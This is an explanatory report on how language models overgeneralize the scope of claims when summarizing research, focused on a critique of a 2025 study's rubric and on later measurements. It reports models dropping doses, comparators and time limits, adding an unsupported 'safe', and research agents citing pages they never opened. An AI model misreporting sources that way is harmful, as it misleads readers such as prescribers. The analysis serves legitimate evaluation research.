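# Why language models overgeneralize in summaries, and whether training incentives explain it

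## What does it mean for a summary to be fluent, faithful or overgeneralized?

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, choosing each word by its estimated probability given everything that comes before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to summarize long or technical documents. The summaries usually read well, but some contain claims broader than anything in the document. For example, a summary might turn a result about one group of patients over six months into a general claim about the treatment. The usual explanation is that training rewards confident, readable text more than exact text. Judging that explanation requires some care with terms, because most of the research on training deals with how sure a model sounds, while overgeneralization concerns how widely a claim applies.

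### Fluency and fidelity

Fluency is how natural, coherent and easy to read a text is, regardless of its accuracy. Researchers have rated the two separately for years. In *SummEval* (2020), which re-examined methods for scoring summaries, crowd workers and experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) defines fluency as the quality of the grammar and writing in individual sentences, coherence as how well the sentences fit together, relevance as how well the summary selects key points, and consistency as agreement with the facts of the article. In what follows, "fluency" includes coherence. Under this scheme, a summary can score 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency.

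Fidelity, which most of the literature calls faithfulness, means that a summary makes the same claims as its source, about the same people or things and with the same strength. It depends on whether the two texts agree, not on whether the claims are true. Suppose a newspaper misprints the length of a 600-metre bridge as 900 metres. A summary that repeats the 900 figure is faithful, even though the figure is wrong. If the model instead gives 600 because it picked up the right length elsewhere, the summary is true but unfaithful.

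*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes a real example of the second kind of case. A BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London did not give the year of the election. One model's summary correctly gave it as 2016, but in the same sentence called the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and put him in the wrong party. Maynez and colleagues argue that true additions from background knowledge should be acceptable in a summary. In their own study, however, annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found that more than 90 per cent of the additions from outside the article were wrong.

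Newer systems do much better than those of 2020, but borderline cases remain. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 summary sentences, some of them from GPT-5, and created a category called "Out-Dependent" for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. One summary credited the golfer Jack Nicklaus with Masters victories where the article mentioned only green jackets, which are given to winners of the Masters. About 9 per cent of sentences, averaged over the models, fell into this category. The older definition of consistency doesn't settle how to classify such sentences, because its only test is whether a summary makes up "untrue information".

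### Scope, certainty and advice

The scope of a claim is the range of people, times and conditions it applies to. Its certainty is how strongly the writer asserts it, whatever the scope. Qualifiers, such as a population, a dose, a period or a comparison, limit scope. Hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", lower certainty. A summary overgeneralizes when one of its claims has a broader scope than the matching claim in the source.

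Summaries have to leave out detail, which is usually harmless in a report of an event but risky in a general statement. Shortening "forty patients in a Norwegian trial improved" to "forty patients in a trial improved" leaves a weaker claim that must be true if the original is. Shortening "patients over 60 improve on this drug" to "patients improve on this drug" makes the claim broader, because it now includes younger patients, about whom the original gives no information.

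Invented sentences help distinguish three changes that are easy to confuse. The source sentence is "Drug X may have lowered blood pressure in women over 60 during a 12-week trial."

- "Drug X lowered blood pressure in women over 60 during a 12-week trial." The hedge has gone and certainty is higher. The scope is exactly what it was.
- "Drug X may lower blood pressure." The hedge is still there, but the women, their age and the twelve weeks have disappeared, so the scope is much wider.
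- "Doctors should consider drug X for women over 60." The population survives and the tone is cautious, yet a description has become a recommendation. It rests on a judgement about side effects, costs and alternatives that appears nowhere in the source.

A summary can be cautious about certainty and still overgeneralize. The sentence "the study suggests that drug X works" is hedged, but its scope is very broad because it doesn't name the patient group, the period or the outcome. Anyone who checks a summary only for overconfidence will miss this.

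A generic is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantifier such as "some" or "most". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which would stop being a generic if it began with "many". Generics leave the quantity open. "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can refer to some people, many or all, and earlier experiments, mostly with undergraduates, found that readers took generics to cover nearly every member of the category. Researchers also disagree about how to classify a generic that follows "the study suggests that". Peters and colleagues class it as a hedged claim, while earlier work called it a hedged generic. Treating scope and certainty separately removes the need to choose, because the sentence is generic in scope and hedged in certainty.

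Human writers can also broaden a finding's scope while making it less certain. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, matched findings in scientific papers with reports of them in news stories and tweets, and had people with degrees in the relevant fields compare them. In their opening example, a paper had found a correlation between fathers talking about weight and adolescents dieting. The news version broadened the claim to "parents" and "kids" and turned the correlation into causation, but it was less certain because it said only that this "could" happen. Across all 800 pairs, the level of certainty changed in 60 per cent. It rose in only about a third of the pairs, so it fell in a little over a quarter. Changes in generality were more one-sided, especially on Twitter, where 67 per cent of reports were broader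 than the paper and 17 per cent narrower. These figures are rough, because the annotators agreed with one another only a little more than chance would predict, and the study's definition of certainty includes phrases like "mainly observed for", which arguably limit scope.

### A worked example: dulaglutide

A trial of dulaglutide, an injected drug for type 2 diabetes, reached a carefully limited conclusion. Among youths with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking metformin or basal insulin, weekly doses of 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg improved blood sugar control more than placebo through 26 weeks, and had no effect on body-mass index. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compares thousands of machine summaries with their sources, quotes a summary of this conclusion by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. In that summary, the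 drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes.

| The source's conclusion | The model's sentence | What a prescriber could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg, once a week | No dose or schedule | Other doses or intervals work equally well |
| Superior to placebo | "Effective", with no comparison | The drug matches or beats the established treatments |
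| Through 26 weeks | No period | Control lasts for years |
| With or without metformin or basal insulin | No other treatment | The drug can take the place of metformin or insulin |
| No effect on body-mass index | No mention | Patients will also lose weight |
| "Was" superior | "Is" effective | The outcome of one trial is a standing property of the drug |

Some of the omissions are more serious than others. A doctor will look up the dose before writing a prescription, but nothing in the model's sentence would prompt them to check how long the trial lasted or what the drug was compared with. The omitted result on body-mass index is strictly a separate negative finding rather than a qualifier, and it matters because doctors associate this class of drugs with weight loss in adults. The model also added the word "safe", although the trial's conclusion contains no claim about safety and the investigators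 reported on it only elsewhere in the abstract.

The model kept the population, "youths with type 2 diabetes", so it did not extend a finding about young people to everyone. It also didn't remove any hedges, because the original had none. The model broadened the investigators' claim but stated it with the same certainty, so a tendency to sound more certain does not describe the error very well.

The investigators' concluding sentence was already broader than the trial. According to *Pediatric diabetes update*, participants had to be between 10 and 18 years old, with a body-mass index above the 85th percentile and glycated haemoglobin (a measure of blood sugar over recent months) between 6.5 and 11.0 per cent, and those on metformin or insulin had to be on stable doses. The concluding sentence mentions none of these limits. Faithfulness depends on whether a summary matches its source text,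 so a summary that repeats this broad conclusion is still faithful.

The model's sentence is not plainly false either. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, a review of this class of drugs in young people, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved dulaglutide from the age of 10. Side effects of some kind affected 69 per cent of the placebo group, 75 per cent of the lower-dose group and 73 per cent of the higher-dose group. Nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea were more frequent on the drug, though mostly mild and brief. A specialist might well accept "effective and safe treatment option" as a fair description of the drug. But that is not the conclusion in the trial's text, and a reader who asked for a summary of that text has no way to see where the model goes beyond it.

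How unfaithful the dulaglutide sentence looks depends on the reader's definition of fidelity. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs a model acting as judge to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to reject when in doubt. A sentence that calls dulaglutide a "safe" option without specifying a dose or duration would fail. Under the scheme of Ding and colleagues, an annotator who found the regulator's approval might label it Out-Dependent. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues used a model to advise human annotators. The model's instructions count a sentence as consistent even when it omits details or replaces specific terms with broader ones, provided it keeps the original information. A careful judge could pass the dulaglutide sentence under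 that rule. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous* (2025) calls the problem "decontextualization", the removal of crucial context in a way that significantly alters the meaning, but lists it among the things that make a sentence hard to evaluate at all.

### How a model learns to write summaries

Developers train a chatbot's model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the word that actually follows would have received a higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments the model predicts well, which requires grammar, many facts and the usual patterns of each kind of document. The result is called a base model. Given the opening lines of a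 press release, it will continue in the style of one.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely wording. If people who condense research tend to leave out the dose, then leaving out the dose is the better prediction. Human writers vary on this. The American Diabetes Association's press release on the dulaglutide trial, *Data Shows Potential Breakthrough Treatment Option for Glucose Management in Adolescents*, includes the doses, the comparison with placebo and the 26 weeks in its body but omits them all from its headline. Maynez and colleagues saw the problem in earlier systems, which learned by raising the probability of a human-written summary word by word. They wrote that this method "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". The human summaries in their data were the opening sentences of BBC articles and often contained true information that the rest of the article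 lacked, so a model that imitated them perfectly would have learned to add information missing from the text it was summarizing.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers, using the same prediction method. A base model may respond to "summarize this article" by continuing the article. After instruction tuning, it writes a summary, and how it handles qualifiers depends partly on how the example summaries handled them.

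Preference tuning comes next, training the model further towards outputs that people, or a model used in their place, rate higher. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers as the raters would, and then adjust the chatbot's model so that its answers get higher scores. Each choice applies to the whole answer and doesn't include a reason. A rater who has not read the source closely will notice a clumsy sentence but probably not a missing comparator.

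Peters and Chin-Yee conjecture that raters' preferences cause overgeneralization, or at least worsen it, because raters may favor confident answers that seem to apply widely and mark down hedged or highly precise ones. The studies they cite found that RLHF led models to express unwarranted confidence or made them less able to hedge. Those findings are about certainty, so they don't directly explain why the dulaglutide sentence lost the limits on its scope.

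Models may learn to widen claims during these stages of training, or the effect may come from how people ask for summaries and score them. If training is the cause, overgeneralization is a structural failure, an error that comes from how the model was trained and persists across reasonable prompts, settings and scoring methods. A prompting artefact is an apparent failure that disappears with a reasonable change in the request or the settings. For example, a model may leave out doses and comparators when the user simply requests a summary, but restore all of them when the user asks for them. A rubric artefact is an apparent failure that the scoring rule produces. For example, a rule that treats every "is" in place of "was" as an overgeneralization will find a great many, and the failure is a rubric artefact if other valid measures do not find them.

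## How often do language models broaden the claims they summarize?

The most direct measurement comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), the source of the dulaglutide example. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked each one for conclusions broader than those of the original text. Later studies of news answers, research reports and other kinds of summary also reported high error rates, but most of them measured different errors, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2025 results.

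### The design of the 2025 study

Peters and Chin-Yee used 200 abstracts and 100 full-length articles as source texts. They took the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight journals, working backwards from December 2023. Four were general medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*), and the others were *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. The full-length articles all reported clinical studies and came from the same four medical journals. The abstracts yielded 4,300 summaries and the articles 600.

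Four of the ten models were in wide use when the study began in January 2024: Meta's LLaMA 2 70B, Anthropic's Claude 2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which then powered OpenAI's ChatGPT. In March 2025 the researchers tested six newer ones: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. They used some models through the public chat websites and others through an API, a programming interface that lets the user set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The basic prompt was a request for a summary. In one variant the researchers told the model to work step by step, and in another, the accuracy prompt, they told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

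Two experts in corpus analysis and science communication then classified the conclusions of every source text and summary as "generalized" or "restricted". A text counted as generalized if it stated a result as a generic claim, put it in the present tense or turned it into a recommendation. A third researcher, who did not know which texts were summaries, applied the same rules to 100 of the texts. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is high for judgements about language. Readers can evidently apply the rules consistently, but that alone doesn't show that the rules identify real changes of scope.

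Each text received a single label, so a summary that drops one qualifier counts the same as one that drops six. The study's percentages are shares of summaries rather than claims.

### Two ways of counting

The paper reports two rates of overgeneralization. For the "overall" rate, the researchers counted the summaries with generalized conclusions and subtracted the number of source texts that already had them. For the "specific" rate, they compared each summary with its own source and counted the pairs in which the source was restricted but the summary was generalized.

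The overall rate is a net figure, in which each summary that narrows its source cancels out one that broadens it. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions, compared with 65 of the summaries ChatGPT-4o produced with the basic prompt, which makes its overall rate 45 per cent. Comparing each summary with its own abstract shows that the model broadened 48 conclusions and narrowed 3, a difference of 45.

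Subtracting the number of narrowed summaries from the number of broadened ones can hide errors. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13, so its net count is minus 3 (the published table prints 0). Someone who saw only the net count might think the model never broadened a claim.

Both rates also understate how often the models broadened conclusions that could be broadened, because they include abstracts whose conclusions were already generalized, which can't count as specific overgeneralizations. Only 80 of the medical abstracts had restricted conclusions. Of those, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 (60 per cent) and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 (89 per cent).

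This ceiling matters far more for the other half of the abstracts, the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. Of all 200 abstracts, 108 had generalized conclusions, and only 20 of those were medical, so 88 of the multidisciplinary abstracts must already have been generalized. The models had almost no room to broaden these under the study's rules. GPT-4 Turbo's net count on all 200 abstracts was 33, of which 30 came from the medical ones. GPT-3.5's was 14, all from medical abstracts. The six newer models summarized only medical abstracts. So although the study drew on *Nature* and *Science*, it almost entirely measured how models treat medical findings.

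### What an odds ratio of 39 means

For all ten models combined, the odds of containing a broad claim were about twice as high for the summaries as for the original abstracts. Individual models varied widely around that figure. The odds ratio was about 2.6 for GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, 3.2 for DeepSeek, 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3.

Odds ratios are close to ratios of rates for rare events but differ greatly from them for common ones, and broad conclusions are common. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. Among the medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions and 80 did not, so the odds were 0.25. Among LLaMA 3.3's summaries of them with the basic prompt, 89 did and 11 did not, so the odds were about 8.1. That gives an odds ratio of about 32, although generalized conclusions were only about four and a half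 times as common in the summaries. (The published 39 comes from a regression, a statistical model that also accounts for prompts, temperature and the repeated use of the same abstracts.) A rate of 20 per cent can at most become five times as high, because it can't go above 100 per cent. The paper describes the tendency as having increased to "39 times", which is easy to misread as a ratio of rates.

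The pooled figure is also a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that the rate doubled. Of the 200 abstracts, 54 per cent had generalized conclusions, and doubling those odds brings the rate to roughly 70 per cent.

Five of the ten models differed significantly from the abstracts by Peters and Chin-Yee's own threshold, though they report six. Because they ran several analyses, they required a p-value below 0.025 for this one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no real tendency either way. The sixth model, ChatGPT-4.5, had a p-value of 0.047.

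The remaining four were GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models, for which the paper found no significant difference. This doesn't rule out a tendency to broaden. Claude 2's odds ratio was 0.9 and Claude 3.5's was 1.3, but Claude 3.7's was 2.3, nearly the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 2.4. Claude 3.7 broadened 22 of the medical abstracts and narrowed 2. If broadening and narrowing were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The regression uses all 200 abstracts as its reference and adjusts for prompt and temperature, which may be why its result is less clear-cut. Claude 2 had no measurable tendency to broaden, and the later Claude models had a smaller one than most of their competitors.

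### Did newer models get worse?

The paper reports that newer models overgeneralized more than older ones, but their headline rates are not directly comparable. The older models' rates come from 200 abstracts, half of which left little room for broadening, while the newer models' rates come from the 100 medical abstracts alone. GPT-4 Turbo's rate is 16.5 per cent on the full set (misprinted as 15.5 in an earlier draft of the paper) and 30 per cent on the medical abstracts. ChatGPT-4o's rate of 45 per cent is nearly three times GPT-4 Turbo's rate on the full set, but only one and a half times its rate on the same medical abstracts.

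The table compares all ten models on the 100 medical abstracts with the basic prompt. Twenty of the abstracts themselves had generalized conclusions.

| Model | Group | Access | Summaries with generalized conclusions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Older | API | 19 | −1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | API | 34 | 14% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | API | 50 | 30% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Older | API | 51 | 31% |
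| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | Website | 31 | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | Website | 40 | 20% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | Website | 41 | 21% |
| DeepSeek | Newer | Website | 46 | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | Website | 65 | 45% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Newer | API | 89 | 69% |

The newer models did worse on average, at 32 per cent against 18.5 per cent for the older ones, but two models account for most of that difference. The median, which is less sensitive to extreme values, rises only from 22 to 23.5 per cent. Four of the six newer models scored lower than both GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

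The evidence that newer models do worse is stronger within each company's line of models. Claude went from −1 to 11 to 20 per cent, and LLaMA from 31 to 69. OpenAI's models rose from 14 to 30 to 45, then fell to 21 with ChatGPT-4.5, which was available only as a research preview at the time. But the older models were all tested through the API at a temperature of 0.7, while most of the newer ones were tested through websites whose settings the companies don't fully disclose. Both temperature and prompt affected the results. LLaMA is the only family tested with the same access and temperature in both periods, so its rise is the clearest evidence that a newer model can be much worse, though it comes from a single pair of models.

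### Comparison with expert summaries

People overgeneralize too, as Wührl and colleagues found in news reports and tweets, so a model's rate is more informative when compared with a human rate. Peters and Chin-Yee took their human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarize new medical research for expert readers. Each of the 100 full-length articles in the study had such a summary. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized each article once, and ChatGPT-4, the website version of GPT-4 Turbo, summarized each one three times.

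The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. The odds of containing such conclusions were 6.72 times as high for the models' summaries as for the articles, and 4.85 times as high as for the experts' summaries (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If the experts' rate had been 20 per cent, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean a rate of about 55 per cent for the models, less than three times as high.

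The odds ratio of 4.85 is an average of very different results. Compared with the experts, GPT-4 Turbo through the API had an odds ratio of about 2, which was not significant at the study's corrected threshold. ChatGPT-4o's was 17 and DeepSeek's was 29. The three runs of ChatGPT-4 on the same articles gave 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5, so any figure from a single run is rough. The average also depends on the choice of models. Four of the six sets of summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and none came from a Claude or LLaMA model.

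DeepSeek's result also depended heavily on what it summarized. Its odds ratio against the original text was 3.2 for abstracts and about 41 for full articles. The figures come from different baselines and slightly different prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that results on abstracts do not apply to full articles.

As Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, their human writers were unusually careful. Specialists who write for other specialists have little reason to inflate a finding, and their readers would notice if they did. The models received no instructions about audience, so their task was not quite the same as the human writers'. A university press office or a general news site would set a lower standard for comparison. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) applied automatic classifiers to 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and their coverage, and found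 that journalists tended to understate the certainty of findings in abstracts and to overstate findings from limitations sections.

Some coverage of the 2025 study shows that human summarizers broaden claims too. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* said that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases. That figure comes from one model with one prompt on medical abstracts, and the study assessed whether conclusions were broader than the source text, not whether they were wrong. The paper's abstract describes its odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely". Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated the fivefold figure and applied it to all 4,900 summaries, although the comparison with experts involved only the 600 summaries of full articles.

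### Evidence from newer models

A brief search in October 2026 found no replication of the Peters and Chin-Yee test on current frontier models. A 2026 study by Peters and colleagues examined how people and models interpret generic sentences, but it did not repeat the summary test.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) made the nearest measurement on recent systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion that has some support but is "stronger or broader" than the evidence as a whole warrants. Their method first extracts a report's main conclusions. One model then searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A third model scores the conclusion against the collected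 evidence from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). They treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

On the largest of the four sets of questions, 27 per cent of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or higher. The share was 29 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52 for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 for Gemini Deep Research. For two open research agents, QUEST and DR Tulu, it was 55 and 61 per cent. Most of these conclusions scored exactly 3. Only 2 to 6 per cent of conclusions from the OpenAI and Claude models scored 4 or 5, compared with 35 per cent of Gemini's.

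These rates combine broadened scope with raised certainty, and Singha Roy and colleagues give no separate rate for each. They use "scope expansion" for turning a result about a particular setup into a general conclusion, which is overgeneralization in the sense used here. For example, one report claimed that models based on self-attention (the mechanism behind most language models) need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. The cited evidence supported such advantages only in particular comparisons, and suggested the opposite where training data were scarce. Another pattern, "premature closure", covers phrases that raise certainty, such as "definitively proves".

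The scoring is also less reliable than the 2025 human coding. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and when the judging model gave a 3 or more, the person compared with it agreed 62 per cent of the time. The two people did not always agree with each other, so much of the disagreement reflects how hard the judgement is. The exact percentages are less reliable than the large gaps between systems.

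An agent can also misreport a document because it never read it. Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent, relying mostly on search results. To test how much this mattered, Singha Roy and colleagues turned off web search and gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 23 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 51 per cent for Sonnet 5, so unread pages explain only part of the overstatement.

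The companies rank differently than in 2025, when Claude models stayed closest to their sources. This is evidence against treating the 2025 results as a lasting property of Claude models, but it doesn't prove that the ranking has reversed, because drawing a conclusion from a dozen documents is a different task from condensing one abstract.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had people compare human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on five collections of documents. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. So even with 2026 models, the more coherent summary can be the less faithful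 one. But the faithfulness scores don't separate changes in a claim's scope from other errors.

A closer measure of broadening is its count of modifiers per noun phrase, which was higher in human summaries than in the models' summaries in every collection, even though the human summaries were shorter. Some of those modifiers will be qualifiers, but many modifiers don't limit a claim, so the models' lower count is only a hint that qualifiers are missing.

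### News and medical evidence

The largest recent studies of AI errors concern news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with 22 media organizations in 18 countries. Journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The full report by the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of responses. Sourcing problems, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that never made it, were the most common and affected 31 per cent of responses. Gemini had them in 72 per cent of its responses, while every other assistant had them in less than 25 per cent. The Sofia Globe adds that 20 per cent of responses had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information.

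The share of the assistants' answers about BBC news that had significant issues fell from 51 per cent in a February 2025 BBC study to 37 per cent in the later study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

None of these headline rates measures overgeneralization separately from other errors. A wrong attribution misreports the source but doesn't broaden the claim, and an out-of-date answer may match an old article. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists "over-confident tone" among the faults that journalists found, but that concerns certainty, not scope. News also gives assistants fewer chances to overgeneralize than research does, because most of it reports particular events. The 45 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often assistants broaden claims, though it is good evidence that they misreport their sources.

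In medicine, most research that directly examines whether summaries broaden claims predates current models. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tang and colleagues, which found that model summaries of medical evidence could overgeneralize by leaving out attributes such as the subtype of a disease. More recent work tests related skills. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts assessed papers on microbes and cancer, and most of the models' ratings fell within one level of the experts' consensus. The models could also name a study's limitations when asked, but a model that can do this might still leave them out when asked only for a summary.

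*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared how strong a paper's main result appeared to one model when it read different parts of the paper. In some fields, the result usually appeared stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. Comparing a summary with the abstract can't detect this difference. The study looked only at certainty, and its papers came from a few journals at one publisher.

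## How much of the measured error comes from the scoring rubric?

Peters and Chin-Yee counted an error when a summary contained a generalized conclusion and its source did not. Under their rules, almost any conclusion in the present tense counts as generalized, so some of the errors in their tables may be changes in grammar rather than scope. The published figures don't show how many. The same rules also miss real errors, because a summary in the past tense can omit the dose, comparator and time limit without being counted as an error.

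### Three rules applied to three summaries

The rubric classifies a text as generalized if it meets any one of three rules. The generics rule covers present-tense claims with no quantifier in the subject. The present-tense rule covers any result stated in the present tense, on the grounds that the past tense refers to a particular sample and doesn't extend the finding to the present. The "action guiding" rule covers recommendations, which researchers may have avoided because their evidence was too weak.

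Peters and Chin-Yee give nine examples, three for each rule. One example of a generic comes from a summary of an abstract on bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. In the abstract, surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers and fewer cancer deaths than no surgery among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that bariatric surgery "is associated" with both. Its summary keeps the population and the comparison, and claims only an association. Neither sentence has a quantifier before "bariatric surgery", so only the change from "was" to "is" makes the summary generic.

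One example of the present-tense rule is a summary of a study on coffee. According to the abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature atrial contractions (a type of extra heartbeat) per day than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The summary still counts as an overgeneralization, even though the model added a hedge that the source sentence lacked. That is consistent, since a hedge can't restore lost scope, but this summary had lost little. The source sentence names no group of patients, and "increase" implies the comparison with avoiding caffeine.

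The third example involves advice. An abstract described its results as relevant to clinical practice, "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention", which means preventing further illness in people who already have a disease. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary, the findings suggest that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for patients with established cardiovascular disease, particularly men. Advising doctors to prefer a diet is stronger than supporting its use, so the claim did change. But the source sentence was already close to a recommendation, and it was in the present tense, which the rules would normally count as generalized. The coders may have treated the sentence as a comment on the results rather than a result.

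The boundaries between the rules are also unclear. DeepSeek called an operation on the leg veins "a safe and effective treatment option", which the paper counts as advice, but it counts LLaMA's almost identical phrase about dulaglutide as a generic. The inconsistency doesn't affect the totals, because matching any one rule is enough, but it makes any breakdown by rule less informative.

In three of the nine examples (the surgery, the coffee and one about genital herpes), the summary changes little except the tense. The other six also change something of substance. LLaMA 3.3 dropped a 90-day limit from a comparison of two drugs that prevent blood clots. ChatGPT-4o turned a factor that "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes into one that "lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee chose the examples at random, but they took three for each rule, so the three-to-six split does not estimate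 the proportions in the whole study.

### The score as a count of tense changes

The paper breaks the results down by rule for the four older models. The table shows how many summaries out of 200 contained each kind of change, beside the total of specific overgeneralizations.

| Model and prompt | Specific overgeneralizations | Past to present tense | Non-generic to generic | Description to advice |
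|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic | 23 | 23 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 23 | 23 | 31 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | 33 | 33 | 31 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, basic | 41 | 41 | 51 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, step by step | 39 | 39 | 41 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy | 47 | 47 | 47 | 10 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, basic | 43 | 43 | 53 | 5 |
| Claude 2, basic | 10 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

The first two columns of figures are identical. In the other direction, the number of summaries that narrowed their source also equals the number that moved from present to past tense in all eight rows. The preprint by Peters and Chin-Yee has the same counts as the published article.

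The definitions explain the match. The study defines generics as present-tense statements, and recommendations are nearly always in the present tense too, since "should be considered" concerns what to do now. A text that contains either one therefore nearly always meets the present-tense rule as well, so the label "generalized" in effect means that a text has a conclusion in the present tense. If a summary has such a conclusion and its source doesn't, the pair counts as both a past-to-present shift and a specific overgeneralization.

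Different sets of summaries could produce equal totals, but that is very unlikely when the totals match in all sixteen cases. Peters and Chin-Yee have published spreadsheets of the generalized conclusions they identified, so this could be checked pair by pair.

Despite the match, many of GPT-4 Turbo's 41 summaries probably dropped a population or a quantifier as well as changing the tense, but the totals don't show how many. Only one row gives a minimum for summaries that changed tense without becoming newly generic. With the accuracy prompt, GPT-3.5 changed the tense in 33 summaries and introduced generics in 31, so there were at least two. Some of the new generics may also be only a change of verb, as the surgery example shows.

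The rules can produce both false negatives and false positives, as two invented examples show. "Dulaglutide was safe and effective in youths with type 2 diabetes" would pass because it is in the past tense and gives no advice, even though it omits the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period and adds a claim about safety. A sentence that repeated every qualifier in the trial's conclusion but said "is superior to placebo" would fail because it is in the present tense.

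As one remedy, Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers add a hidden instruction telling models to summarize results in the past tense. This could bring the overgeneralization score close to zero without restoring any qualifiers. The high agreement between the study's raters is also less impressive, because people rarely disagree about whether a verb is in the past tense.

The paper gives only totals for the six newer models. The same definitions apply, so the match probably holds for LLaMA 3.3's 71 overgeneralizations and ChatGPT-4o's 48, but the published tables aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

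### Convention or real widening?

The argument for counting tense is that "was superior" reports what happened in a trial, while "is superior" describes a lasting property of the drug. The argument against is that English speakers often report findings in the present tense without meaning to claim more. Someone who says "the study found that coffee is harmless" may be thinking only of that study. Leading journals evidently accept the present tense, since 88 of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals already had generalized conclusions.

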